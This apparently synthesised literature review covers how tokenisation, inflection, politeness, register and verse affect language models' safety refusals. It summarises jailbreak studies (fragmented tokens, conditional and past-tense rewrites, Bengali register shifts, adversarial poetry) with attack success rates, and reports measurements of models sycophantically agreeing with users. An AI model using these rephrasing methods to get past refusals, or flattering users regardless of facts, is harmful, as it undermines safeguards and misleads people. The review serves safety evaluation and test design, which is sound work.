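Tamil and Turkish are both agglutinative, yet Llama 3.1's tokeniser uses about five times as many tokens per word for Tamil as for Turkish. GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts the Tamil figure by three-quarters, so morphology alone does not explain the high count. Even with the best tokeniser, Tamil uses more tokens per word than English, partly because Tamil words are longer.

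Writing systems explain some of these differences. Before a tokeniser merges characters, it splits the text into word-like chunks, and no token can span two chunks. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) examines tokenisers that allow only letters inside a chunk. In the Hindi and Tamil scripts, a vowel after a consonant is usually written as a sign attached to the consonant, and Unicode classes these signs as marks, not letters. A letters-only rule therefore splits words in the middle, however large the vocabulary. The tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o allows these marks inside chunks, which may partly explain its lower fertility in Indian languages.

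Fertility also depends on how a tokenizer divides its vocabulary among languages. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which changing only the number of tokens reserved for each language lowered fertility by 15% to 30% for underserved languages.

Raja went further and built VerChol, a tokeniser based on Tamil grammar. It first looks up the whole word in its vocabulary. If the word isn't there, VerChol uses a dictionary and a list of suffixes to split it into a root and endings. If that fails, it uses syllables or single characters. Raja tested it on the 483,313 different words that occur at least three times in Tamil Wikipedia.

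| Tokeniser | Vocabulary size | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| VerChol | 32,991 | 1.86 |
| VerChol, smaller version | 12,991 | 1.89 |
| Byte pair encoding, trained on Tamil Wikipedia | 16,000 | 2.85 |
| Sarvam-1, made for Indian languages | 68,096 | 3.52 |

The fall from 3.52 to 1.86 means 47% fewer tokens, but the comparison favours VerChol. The comparison counts each different word once, so a word that occurs three times counts as much as one that occurs a million times. On a benchmark of ordinary sentences, Sarvam-1's tokeniser needs only 2.17 tokens per Tamil word. Sarvam-1's vocabulary also has to serve several languages, whereas VerChol's is entirely Tamil and comes partly from the same Wikipedia text as the test. A fairer comparison is between the smaller VerChol and the byte pair encoding trained on Tamil Wikipedia, which gives a 34% reduction.

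VerChol also keeps its count low by storing 36% of the words whole, including inflected ones. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) points out that fertility can't distinguish the splits a language needs from those caused by a badly allocated vocabulary. Chinese had the highest fertility in that study, even though it lacks inflection. The study attributes this high fertility to the Chinese script and the lack of spaces between words.

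### What broken words do to refusal

In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) found that splitting safety-relevant English words into unfamiliar pieces weakened the refusal signal in small models from five families. They measured whether a model leaned towards refusing or complying at the first word of its answer. Among requests that models had leaned towards refusing, the splits reversed the lean in 80% to 100% of cases, and 48% of those reversals led to a harmful answer. The researchers chose the splits for their effect, so these figures are close to a worst case.

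Li and colleagues attribute the weakness to a gap in safety training. They scanned 30,000 examples from three public alignment collections and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. Those collections are only stand-ins for the private data used to train the tested models. The scan also looked for deliberately disguised prompts, so it can't show how often rare inflected forms occur in safety training. Measuring that for Portuguese or Turkish would require counting word forms in alignment data in those languages.

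Missing examples may not be the whole problem, because adding them did not fully fix it. When Li and colleagues trained models to refuse fragmented requests, attack success fell sharply in three of the five families, but the models also became more reluctant in general, with over-refusal rising by 19 to 61 percentage points. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave no dependable improvement.

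Artificially fragmented English words differ from naturally inflected words because they produce token sequences that the model may never have processed. A standard tokeniser splits a given Turkish word the same way every time, so the model has had the chance to learn that split during pretraining. Even if *anlayabildiklerimizden* is rare, endings such as *-ler* and *-den* occur in many other words. The finding shows that refusal can depend on whether particular words appear in their familiar form, but not that ordinary speech in an inflected language contains unfamiliar forms.

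Models also handle unusual token sequences better than the chain implies. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 benchmarks with the text unchanged but split into unusual tokens, either at random, so that *cat* might become *c* and *at*, or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

| | Random splits | Single characters |
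|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Unusual tokens sometimes helped. Llama's accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits from the right instead of the left. But finer splits generally lowered scores more, and some losses were much larger than average. OLMo's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random splits.

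This evidence is compatible with the finding on refusal, because Zheng and colleagues tested understanding and Li and colleagues tested whether a model refuses. A model could recover the meaning of a broken word and still not refuse. Li and colleagues believe this happens, although their five models could complete only 30% to 60% of a small set of fragmented safety words. Zheng and colleagues' results do count against the simpler idea that splitting a word destroys its meaning. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also reports that harm remained detectable in models' activations across 23 languages, often where the models failed to refuse.

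### Whether heavily split languages fare worse

If natural splitting weakened safeguards, languages with high fertility (more tokens per word) should show worse behaviour. Several studies report this pattern, but it is hard to interpret because fertility also rises as training text becomes scarcer. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared fertility with accuracy on exam questions for ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, and the relationship was statistically significant in 24. According to the paper, a tokeniser learns fewer merges for a language with little text, so the slope probably reflects a shortage of data as well as the splitting.

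*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about a behaviour closer to safety, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. The researchers tested six open models in 38 languages, including five that hardly feature in instruction training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese. For each prompt, they supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and recorded which reply the model gave the higher probability.

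| Share of prompts where the agreeing reply was more likely | High-resource | Low-resource | Hardly any instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues call fertility a structural driver of the increase and describe Sarvam-M as causal evidence. Sarvam-M does well in Indian languages and badly in Khmer and Lao. They credit its results in Indian languages to both its tokeniser and its training data, but both change in the comparison, so it can't show which one mattered.

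Results from Khmer, Lao and Burmese are hard to attribute to inflection, since words in these languages barely inflect. The study's measure of fertility also doesn't work for them. Shah and colleagues count tokens between spaces, but these languages don't regularly put spaces between words, so one "word" can be a whole phrase. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* treats fertility as undefined for them.

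Because the test forces a choice between two replies, a model that understood nothing and had no preference would pick the agreeing one half the time. Mistral's rise from 28% to 57% could therefore mean that it had largely lost the ability to tell the replies apart. That wouldn't explain why several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, unless the wording or tokenisation of the agreeing replies made them more likely.

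Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, separate the effect of fertility from that of training text more carefully. They compared Qwen3-32B's average activations when it answered as an ordinary assistant with those when it played another character, and used the difference as an "assistant direction". They extracted one in each of 31 languages. The direction was longer and more similar to the English one in languages with a larger share of the web.

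They then entered web share and fertility, measured as tokens per character, into the same regression. Web share still predicted both measures. Fertility no longer predicted the length of the direction (p = 0.54), but it predicted similarity to English almost as strongly as web share did (standardised coefficients of −0.43 for fertility and 0.49 for web share). Splitting may therefore affect how a model represents its role, separately from web share.

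Another possible explanation is that web share is a poor measure of Qwen's training data, which probably contains much more Chinese than the web does because a Chinese company built the model. Fertility depends on the text used to build the tokeniser, so it may reflect aspects of the training data that web share does not. The result also concerns the assistant persona, and Yoo and colleagues did not test whether fertility predicts refusal.

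Llama-3.1-8B's tokeniser uses about five times as many tokens per word in Telugu (about 13) as in Turkish (about 2.5). Yet in tests by Atil and colleagues, the model gave unsafe answers to about half of the plain HarmBench requests in both languages. This is a rough comparison, and two languages can't establish a rule.

### Language difficulty or design choices

Researchers have debated for longer whether rich morphology makes a language harder for models in general. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and concludes that most of the difficulty comes from how people build the models. An influential 2018 study of 21 languages found worse results in those with richer morphology, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form. Later studies achieved much of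 the same improvement without removing inflections, by splitting words more sensibly.

The amount of text also needs careful measurement. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Devanagari character three. A gigabyte of Hindi therefore contains less content than a gigabyte of English. The byte premium is the ratio between the bytes two languages need for the same content. *MORFES* (2026), a test of inflection in Modern Greek, summarises a study by Arnett and Bergen in which models did worse in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones. Adjusting the training sets for the byte premium reduced the gap more than anything else.

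That leaves open whether tokenisers work badly because their tokens don't match morphemes. A follow-up by Arnett and colleagues covered 70 languages and found that such mismatches alone didn't explain the differences in performance. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) adds that averages over agglutinative and fusional languages can mislead. In one set of 22 languages, tokens matched morphemes better on average in the agglutinative group, but English had the second-best match overall, and five fusional languages did better than Turkish. On a fuller measure that checked every morpheme boundary, neither group did consistently better.

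Shani and colleagues treat morphology as something that interacts with the tokeniser and the training budget. A feature that causes trouble under one tokeniser may cause almost none under another. This is evidence against a direct effect of grammar, but weaker evidence against the idea that inflection might weaken refusal through its effect on tokenisation, because studies that equalise tokenisation remove that effect. The studies in the review also measure how well models predict text or perform tasks, not how reliably they refuse.

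*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) combines many of the competing explanations in one statistical model, using results from seven open models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. After they controlled for the model and the benchmark, accuracy in a language typically differed from the average by 8 or 9 points. Resource level, script, language family and distance from English (in syntax, sound and geography) together explained 79% of the variation between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks.

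They then added fertility and a measure of how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English. Only this resemblance had a clear effect on both kinds of task. An increase of one standard deviation in resemblance was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding tasks and 9.4 points higher on reasoning tasks. Resource level had a clear effect on reasoning only. The average effects of fertility and of each distance were compatible with zero.

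Those null results don't rule out an effect, because fertility and typological distance overlap heavily with script and family. If nearly every language in a script has high fertility, the regression can't separate the effects of script and fertility. Morphology also overlaps with script and family, and it isn't one of the predictors. The Turkic languages, for instance, are all agglutinative, so a term for language family would absorb much of any effect of agglutination. Resemblance to English could also be a result of tokenisation, in which case controlling for it would hide part of the damage done by splitting words.

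The effect of fertility also differs widely between models. On reasoning tasks, it varied by about six accuracy points on either side of the mean, so splitting words hurt some models considerably and others hardly at all. Safety test results from one model could easily be misleading about the others.

Comparisons with English often change the script along with the grammar. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of small open models that respond mainly to one language. Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters activated almost entirely different parts, even though the words were the same. Shuffling the words of a sentence had much less effect. The researchers didn't alter inflection, but their results suggest that a gap between English and Hindi could come from the script, even without any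 effect from grammar.

### Languages with similar data and different grammar

If inflection were a major cause of weak safeguards, languages with comparable amounts of text should differ in safety according to their grammar. In *Minionese*, Llama-3.1-8B refused almost no requests in either Yoruba, which hardly inflects, or Zulu, which inflects heavily, so refusal can collapse without heavy inflection. Zulu's grammar could still have had a harmful effect, but both failure rates were too close to the maximum for the test to show it. Yoruba's accents and dotted letters may also cause a tokeniser to split its short words, so comparing the two languages tests the effect of inflection better than that of fragmentation.

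Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik avoid the ceiling and share the Cyrillic script. Qwen2.5-14B answered about a quarter of harmful requests in Belarusian but around 90% in the other two. Belarusian nouns have six cases and three genders, while Tajik nouns have no gender and almost no case marking, so the more inflected of the two was far safer. Ivanova links how the refusal direction behaves in each language to how well the model's safety training reaches that language. Belarusian probably benefits from its similarity to Russian, which has far more training text. The comparison can't rule out a small effect of grammar, but any effect was much weaker than whatever protected Belarusian.

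### Changing the inflection alone

Comparing languages always changes several things at once. A better experiment would stay within one language and change only the word forms in a request. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, did something close to this for English, before chat models were in wide use. They replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with other forms of the same word, so that "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" became "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" They wanted to find out whether language systems fail people who speak English as a second language or use a non-standard dialect.

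The researchers changed the forms at random or by searching for the ones that caused the most errors. The table gives scores for a question-answering model on answerable questions and for an English-to-French translation system.

| | Original text | Random forms | Most damaging forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answering questions (F1) | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| ConvS2S, translating (BLEU) | 40.8 | 27.7 | 17.3 |

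The random changes better reflect ordinary variation, and even they lowered the translation system's score by about a third. Brief further training on altered sentences made the models considerably more robust without reducing their performance on standard English. This suggests that much of the weakness came from the models' original training data.

However, most of the altered sentences were ungrammatical, so the experiment measured tolerance of errors, not of natural inflection. A Portuguese or Turkish speaker can often change a verb's form and produce another correct sentence with nearly the same purpose. The systems of 2020 were also much weaker than current ones, and neither task involved refusing anything.

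A literature search found no safety study that varies inflection while holding the language and the intent of the request fixed. The hypothesis that rich morphology itself weakens safeguards is therefore untested.

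## Which grammatical choices and registers a test should vary

A speaker can phrase a request in many grammatical forms, but a translated test set usually contains only one. The translator has decided how polite to be, whether to give a command or ask a question, and whether to say who will carry out the action. A model that refuses the translator's version may answer a different one. In a richly inflected language, many of these choices appear in a verb ending or a pronoun, so a tester can vary them while leaving the vocabulary almost unchanged.

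### One request in Portuguese

The table shows four ways to ask how to change a lock, *trocar uma fechadura*.

| Version | Mood | Address | Who changes the lock | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explique como trocar uma fechadura.* | Command | *você* | Not stated | Neutral to formal |
| *Explica como trocar uma fechadura.* | Command | *tu*, or casual *você* in Brazil | Not stated | Informal |
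| *Poderia explicar como se troca uma fechadura?* | Conditional question | *você* or a more formal title | People in general | Polite |
| *Como trocar uma fechadura* | Infinitive | Nobody | Not stated | Neutral, like a search query |

*Explique* and *explica* both mean "explain" and differ only in their endings. In Portugal, the choice depends mainly on how well the speakers know each other. Many Brazilians call everyone *você* but still say *explica* in conversation, so in Brazil *explica* mostly marks casual speech. *Poderia explicar* ("could you explain") is a question instead of a command. *Como se troca* ("how one changes") refers to people in general changing a lock. *Como trocar* ("how to change") addresses nobody and could be the title of an article.

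"Explain to me" is usually *Me explique* in Brazil and *Explique-me* in Portugal. The mood, form of address and meaning are the same, so the pair is a good way to test whether the variety of Portuguese affects a model's response. The pair is less useful for comparisons within Brazil, where *Explique-me* also sounds more formal.

*P3B3* (2026), a benchmark of 74 dialogues written to suit either variety of Portuguese, found that models tend to use Brazilian forms in their answers. A tester who has a model translate the prompts may therefore unintentionally get a test in Brazilian Portuguese.

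### Mood and indirectness

Mood has the most safety evidence of any feature here, all of it from English. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann et al., 2026) used a language model to rewrite 100 harmful commands from JailbreakBench in seven other forms. These included statements, conditionals, questions in several tenses, and nominalisations, which replace a verb with a noun ("the replacement of a lock"). Sixteen open models answered every version ten times, and an attack counted as successful if any of the ten answers was harmful. Conditionals had the highest success rate for every model, 15 to 71 percentage points above the rate for commands.

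Ten tries make the gap look larger. For a small Gemma model, it was 60 points with ten tries and 24 with one.

Klerings and colleagues trace the problem to the models' training data. In three open collections of post-training data, 59% to 87% of the English prompts ended in a command, depending on the training stage. They then trained a Llama model either on refusals of harmful commands only or on refusals of harmful requests in mixed forms. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer within ten tries.

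| Refusals in training | Command | Present-tense question | Passive question | Nominalisation | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 69% | 76% | 68% | 90% |
| Commands only | 0% | 38% | 49% | 56% | 85% |
| Mixed forms | 23% | 10% | 13% | 10% | 8% |

Mixed training nearly closed the gap for conditionals but made the model less safe on commands. The top row shows a large gap before the model had seen any refusals, so unbalanced refusal data can't be the whole cause. The rewriting may have changed the task as well as the grammar, since a command to write a tutorial is not quite the same request as a question about how something works.

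Other evidence suggests the model does use mood as a cue. Strengthening an internal feature associated with imperative verbs made the small Gemma model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered in another form. Strengthening random features had this effect only 18% of the time. But strengthening the imperative feature also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless requests it had answered, all of which superficially resembled harmful ones.

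In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a large English test of refusals, six of eight models complied slightly less often when harmful instructions were rephrased as questions. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) reported that putting requests in the past tense made several models much less likely to refuse, and argued that safety training carries over better between languages than between tenses. Later results from Yoruba, Zulu and Bashkir suggest that it carries over between languages less well than that paper claimed.

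None of this shows what effect a Portuguese conditional would have. In *poderia explicar* ("could you explain"), the conditional is everyday politeness and softens only the request. A conditional can also make the action asked about hypothetical, as in *como alguém trocaria uma fechadura* ("how someone would change a lock"). A tester should therefore code the verb of asking and the verb for the action separately.

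### Forms of address and politeness

Portuguese speakers choose between *tu*, *você* and titles such as *o senhor* and *a senhora*. Korean speakers mark similar distinctions on the verb. "Tell me" is *allyeojwo* to a friend, *allyeojuseyo* in ordinary polite speech and *allyeojusipsio* in deferential speech. A deferential request might sound like a professional's and an intimate one like a teenager's, which could affect how a model judges the user's purpose.

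In joint tests of AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that two models matched the honorific or informal tone of Korean prompts. This doesn't show whether tone affects refusal, and most research on politeness measures the quality of ordinary answers. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) compared five models in three languages and found no level of politeness that worked best across all the models and languages. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that tone mostly had no significant effect on accuracy, and it left safety to future work.

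Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, measured safety in English by recasting 512 harmful requests in eleven styles, using fixed templates and rewrites by GPT-4.1. They tested sixteen models on these requests, used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses, and reported increases in attack success of up to 57 points.

In that figure, a request probably counts as a success if any of the eleven versions worked, because the rates reported for each model are far too high to be averages across the styles. The table gives the rates by style for the HarmBench requests. Its rate for the original wording is the average across the sixteen models.

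| Wording | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8% |
| Fearful | 13.2% |
| Compassionate | 12.2% |
| Original | 10.4% |
| Sad | 9.8% |
| Polite or formal | 7.8% |
| Flattering | 7.3% |
| Desperate | 4.7% |
| Angry | 4.4% |
| Threatening | 2.8% |
| Scolding | 2.7% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% |

If both sets of figures count answers the same way, only three styles did better than the original, and politeness wasn't one of them. Wording still mattered, with a sixfold difference between the curious and passive-aggressive versions. But unlike a change from *tu* to *você*, these styles add feelings and motives to a request.

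Register also affects a newer model, GPT-5.5. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested it with SORRY-Bench's twenty changes of wording. Slang raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 17.0% to 26.1%, although the average over all twenty changes was only 13.4%. Some of the changes encode the request in a cipher, and a low rate on those may only mean that the model failed to decode it.

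Labeling politeness by verb endings is more reliable than relying on a language model's judgment. *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, used a language model to classify Korean speech levels, but the model often confused the polite and deferential forms. Adding rules that check the verb's suffix raised agreement with human labels from 0.69 to 0.94.

### Missing subjects and word order

In the Portuguese question *Como troco a fechadura?* ("How do I change the lock?"), the verb ending *-o* marks the first person, so the speaker doesn't need a word for "I". *Como se troca a fechadura?* ("How does one change the lock?") leaves the person unspecified. If the act were harmful, the first-person version would suggest that the speaker intends to do it, while the impersonal version could be read as curiosity.

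The closest evidence comes from the English passive, which also lets a speaker leave out the person acting. In the training experiment by Klerings and colleagues, the model trained only on refused commands gave harmful answers to 49% of the passive questions and 38% of the ordinary present-tense ones. The small Gemma model showed no such difference, complying with 10 passive questions and 11 present-tense ones out of 100. Leaving out the actor may therefore add little once a request is a question.

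Coding only whether a pronoun is present would miss many subjects in Portuguese, because they are often left unstated. *Poderia* can mean "I could", "you could" or "she could", and the listener works out which from the context. A useful code distinguishes a stated subject, one shown by the verb ending, one that only the context reveals, and no subject at all.

Inflection can also allow freer word order. In Turkish, the ending on *kilidi* marks the lock as the object, so *Kilidi nasıl değiştiririm?* and *Nasıl değiştiririm kilidi?* both mean "How do I change the lock?" The second sounds more conversational. Reordering a request might separate a harmful verb from its object or produce a pattern that is rare in safety training.

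Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that models can rely too much on sentence patterns. They trained OLMo models on facts in which each subject area had its own sequence of parts of speech. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.92 on the familiar patterns but 0.51 when a question used another area's pattern. It still scored 0.90 when the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites. They also found that sentence patterns could weaken refusals in OLMo and a GPT-4o model. The patterns they used differ in more than word order, and all are English, so the effect of reordering a Turkish request remains untested.

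### Diminutives and gender

A diminutive suffix can make a request sound smaller or friendlier. In *Me dá uma ajudinha para trocar a fechadura?*, *ajuda* ("help") becomes *ajudinha* ("a little help"). On a word for something dangerous, the suffix might play down the danger or produce a form that was rare in the model's safety training. A tester should record what the suffix does in each prompt, because some diminutives are words in their own right. For example, *carrinho* can mean a small car or a supermarket trolley.

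Safety tests in English have examined nominalisation, another kind of derivation, but there is no comparable test for diminutives. Portuguese has a close equivalent to the English nominalisation, as in *a troca da fechadura* ("the replacement of the lock").

Gender agreement can indicate the user's gender. In Portuguese, a woman would write *Fiquei trancada fora de casa* ("I got locked out"), and a man would write *trancado*. A single letter changes the user's apparent gender, whereas English would need an extra phrase. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* cites evidence that refusals vary between demographic groups, so gender endings are worth testing. The tester should code the user's gender separately from that of anyone else in the request, since a model might respond differently to a female user and a female victim.

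### Turkish endings that mark the source

Turkish past-tense endings can indicate how the speaker came to know something. *Kilidi değiştirdi* ("she changed the lock") suggests that the speaker saw it or vouches for it. *Kilidi değiştirmiş* ("she apparently changed the lock") suggests hearsay or inference. Linguists call these endings evidentials and write them as *-DI* and *-mIş*, with capitals for the sounds that vary. A user who describes a crime with *-mIş* might seem to be asking about a rumour, which could make the request look less threatening.

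This would work only if the model understood the endings. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested something close to this in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*. They wrote sentences that attributed a claim to a trustworthy source, such as a text message from the city council, or a doubtful one, such as a neighbour, and left out the final verb for 75 native speakers to supply. Of the answers that used either ending, *-DI* made up 67.7% after trustworthy sources and 51.8% after doubtful ones.

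Ten models completed 200 such sentences in three formats. They filled the gap freely, filled it with a past-tense verb, or chose between the two endings. Most showed no reliable effect of trust, and some reversed direction when the format changed. Two models, Gemma-3-27B and a Turkish version of Gemma-2-9B, shifted in the same direction as the speakers in all three formats. But when the models had to choose between the two endings, no model's shift remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several models.

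Karakaş and Şimşek also report that most models' accuracy in the forced choice was close to chance, between 50% and 58%. These scores overstate the models' weakness because the scoring treats *-DI* as correct after every trustworthy source and *-mIş* after every doubtful one, a rule that people don't follow either. Under that rule, the native speakers' answers would score 58%, level with the best model, though the comparison is rough because the speakers filled the gap freely. Still, the models' inconsistency between formats is better evidence of a weakness than their accuracy.

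The study measured which ending models choose, and a model could understand an ending it uses badly. The study also left out the largest commercial models. A safety test with evidentials should first check that the model can tell from the verb whether a speaker witnessed an event.

### Register in Bengali

The largest safety study of register outside English changes many of these features together. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) introduced BanglaSafe, a set of 879 prompts about 17 kinds of harm, including mobile-payment fraud and forged certificates. Each kind is tied to a Bangladeshi law or a documented source. The prompts come in two English and three Bengali versions, and 18 models answered all of them.

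A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, which native speakers reviewed line by line. In a sample of 143 generated prompts, two reviewers agreed on the register of 94% but on the cultural authenticity of only 52%, mainly because they disagreed about English words mixed into the Bengali.

Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the answers. It labelled an answer "partial" if it named tactics or channels without detailed instructions, and "harmful" if it gave specifics such as prices, scripts or steps.

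| Version | Partial or harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct question | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, from a researcher | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, newspaper style | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, casual and mixed with English | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Bengali, official style | 55.7% | 14.0% |

On matched prompts, newspaper Bengali drew partial or harmful answers 17 percentage points more often than casual Bengali. Whether Bengali looks less safe than English therefore depends on the register, since newspaper Bengali looks worse than a direct English question and casual Bengali looks better. If only detailed harmful answers count, both English versions are less safe than all three Bengali versions.

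The gap between newspaper and casual style appeared in 17 of the 18 models, but its size varied widely, as did the difference from English. The next table combines partial and harmful answers for six of the models.

| Model | English, direct | Bengali, newspaper | Bengali, casual | Bengali, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 37.9% | 14.7% | 23.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.1% | 32.8% | 29.5% | 35.0% |
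| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 87.9% | 70.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.4% | 38.5% | 29.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.2% | 83.3% | 48.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.6% | 95.4% | 73.2% | 88.7% |

The prompts differ in more than grammar, although Islam and colleagues describe the comparison as isolating register. The newspaper prompts use standard verb endings, address nobody directly and are written as a journalist's report. The casual ones use intimate pronouns and endings, conversational particles and more English, and ask for help as a friend or in an emergency. The official ones add an introduction from an officer and references to laws. Any of these differences could have changed the answers.

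The purpose of the request probably mattered a lot. One of the researchers read 200 partial or harmful answers to newspaper prompts and found that 194 were written in the style of a newspaper investigation, often with a byline and section headings. The models seem to have treated the prompt as a writing task. In one published pair, Grok 4.3 justified answering the newspaper version by citing the user's stated aim of raising awareness, which is absent from the casual version.

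The 13-point difference between direct English and newspaper Bengali has the same problem. There was no newspaper version in English, so the difference could come from the language, the journalistic setting or both.

The researchers also searched twelve English safety collections, containing 80,587 prompts, for 20 terms linked to harms in Bangladesh, and found one match. The scarcity of these terms may help explain failures in Bengali, but it can't explain the gap between the newspaper and casual prompts, which use the same terms.

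The judging is reliable enough to support the claim that there is a register gap, but not to establish its exact size. Two native speakers labelled 300 answers and agreed moderately on which were unsafe (kappa 0.59), but much less when they used all four labels (0.29). The judge's agreement with the two speakers was 0.67 and 0.56. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every answer again, the overall rate of partial or harmful answers fell only from 53.6% to 50.0%.

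The guard model Llama Guard 4 flagged only 15.4% of the answers and agreed with the main judge barely better than chance (kappa 0.01). Islam and colleagues attribute this to a stricter threshold. But if the guard had flagged only answers that the judge also called unsafe, kappa would have been about 0.27, so the two must also disagree about which answers are unsafe.

The choice of prompts affects the rates too. Models gave partial or harmful answers to 47.6% of the human-written prompts and 56.9% of the generated ones. The benchmark had no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether models are also more likely to refuse ordinary requests in casual Bengali.

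A narrower experiment could keep the topic, purpose and vocabulary the same and change only the level of address. "Tell me" in Bengali is *bol* to someone very close, *bolo* to a friend and *bolun* to a stranger. If a model refused some of these versions more often than others, the verb ending would be a much more likely cause.

### What to record for each prompt

The table lists codes for each feature and the evidence that it affects safety. "Candidate" means that a literature search found no direct safety test.

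| Feature | What to record | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Command, statement, question, conditional or infinitive, for both the asking and the deed | English; large effects for conditionals, mixed results for questions |
| Nominalisation | Whether a noun replaces the verb for the deed | English |
| Address and honorifics | Pronoun or title, and verb ending | Candidate; English tests cover general politeness only |
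| Subject | Stated, shown by the ending, clear from context, or absent | Candidate; small or no effect of the English passive |
| Word order | Position of the verb and object | Candidate; English tests cover broader sentence patterns |
| Pronoun placement | Before or after the verb, and the variety of the language | Candidate |
| Diminutives | Which word carries the suffix, and what it does | Candidate |
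| Gender | Of the user and of other people, separately | Candidate |
| Evidentials | *-DI*, *-mIş* or neither | Candidate |
| Register as a whole | All the features above, plus vocabulary, purpose and mixing of languages | Bengali; large effect, cause not isolated |

Some features will change together even in a careful test, especially in verse, where a line may need a shorter verb form or a different word order to fit the metre.

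## What metre and prosody add, and what the poetry experiments show

Metre is the regular pattern of syllables or stresses in lines of verse. Prosody is broader and also covers the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech. Turning a request into verse can change much of its grammar, vocabulary and sound at once. If models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly from examples in plain prose, any of these changes could make a refusal less likely.

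### The first large test of verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine developers. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request. They also took 1,200 English prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had a model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite them as verse. Each model answered every prompt once.

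The handwritten poems drew unsafe answers 62% of the time. The machine-written verse did so 43.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the original prose. The table gives the rates for ten of the models.

| Unsafe answers | Original prose | Machine-written verse | Handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.9% | 55.4% | 90% |
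| Kimi K2 Thinking | 5.3% | 39.0% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 9.7% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.8% | 8.9% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62% |

Machine-written verse raised the rate for 24 of the 25 models and in all twelve of the benchmark's categories of harm, with increases of 25 to 45 percentage points across the categories.

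But "universal" is too strong. The three Claude models and the three GPT-5 models all stayed below 10%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on verse than on prose. The abstract's claim that verse produced rates up to 18 times higher fits only Qwen3-Max, which had an unusually low rate on prose. Across all the models, the rate was about five times higher on verse than on prose.

The results for the handwritten poems are harder to interpret. With 20 poems, one answer changes a model's rate by five percentage points, and a rate of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%. The researchers also label the poems "Top 20" in the results table, which suggests that they may have picked them from a larger set. If they chose the most effective ones, the 62% would overstate how well such poems work.

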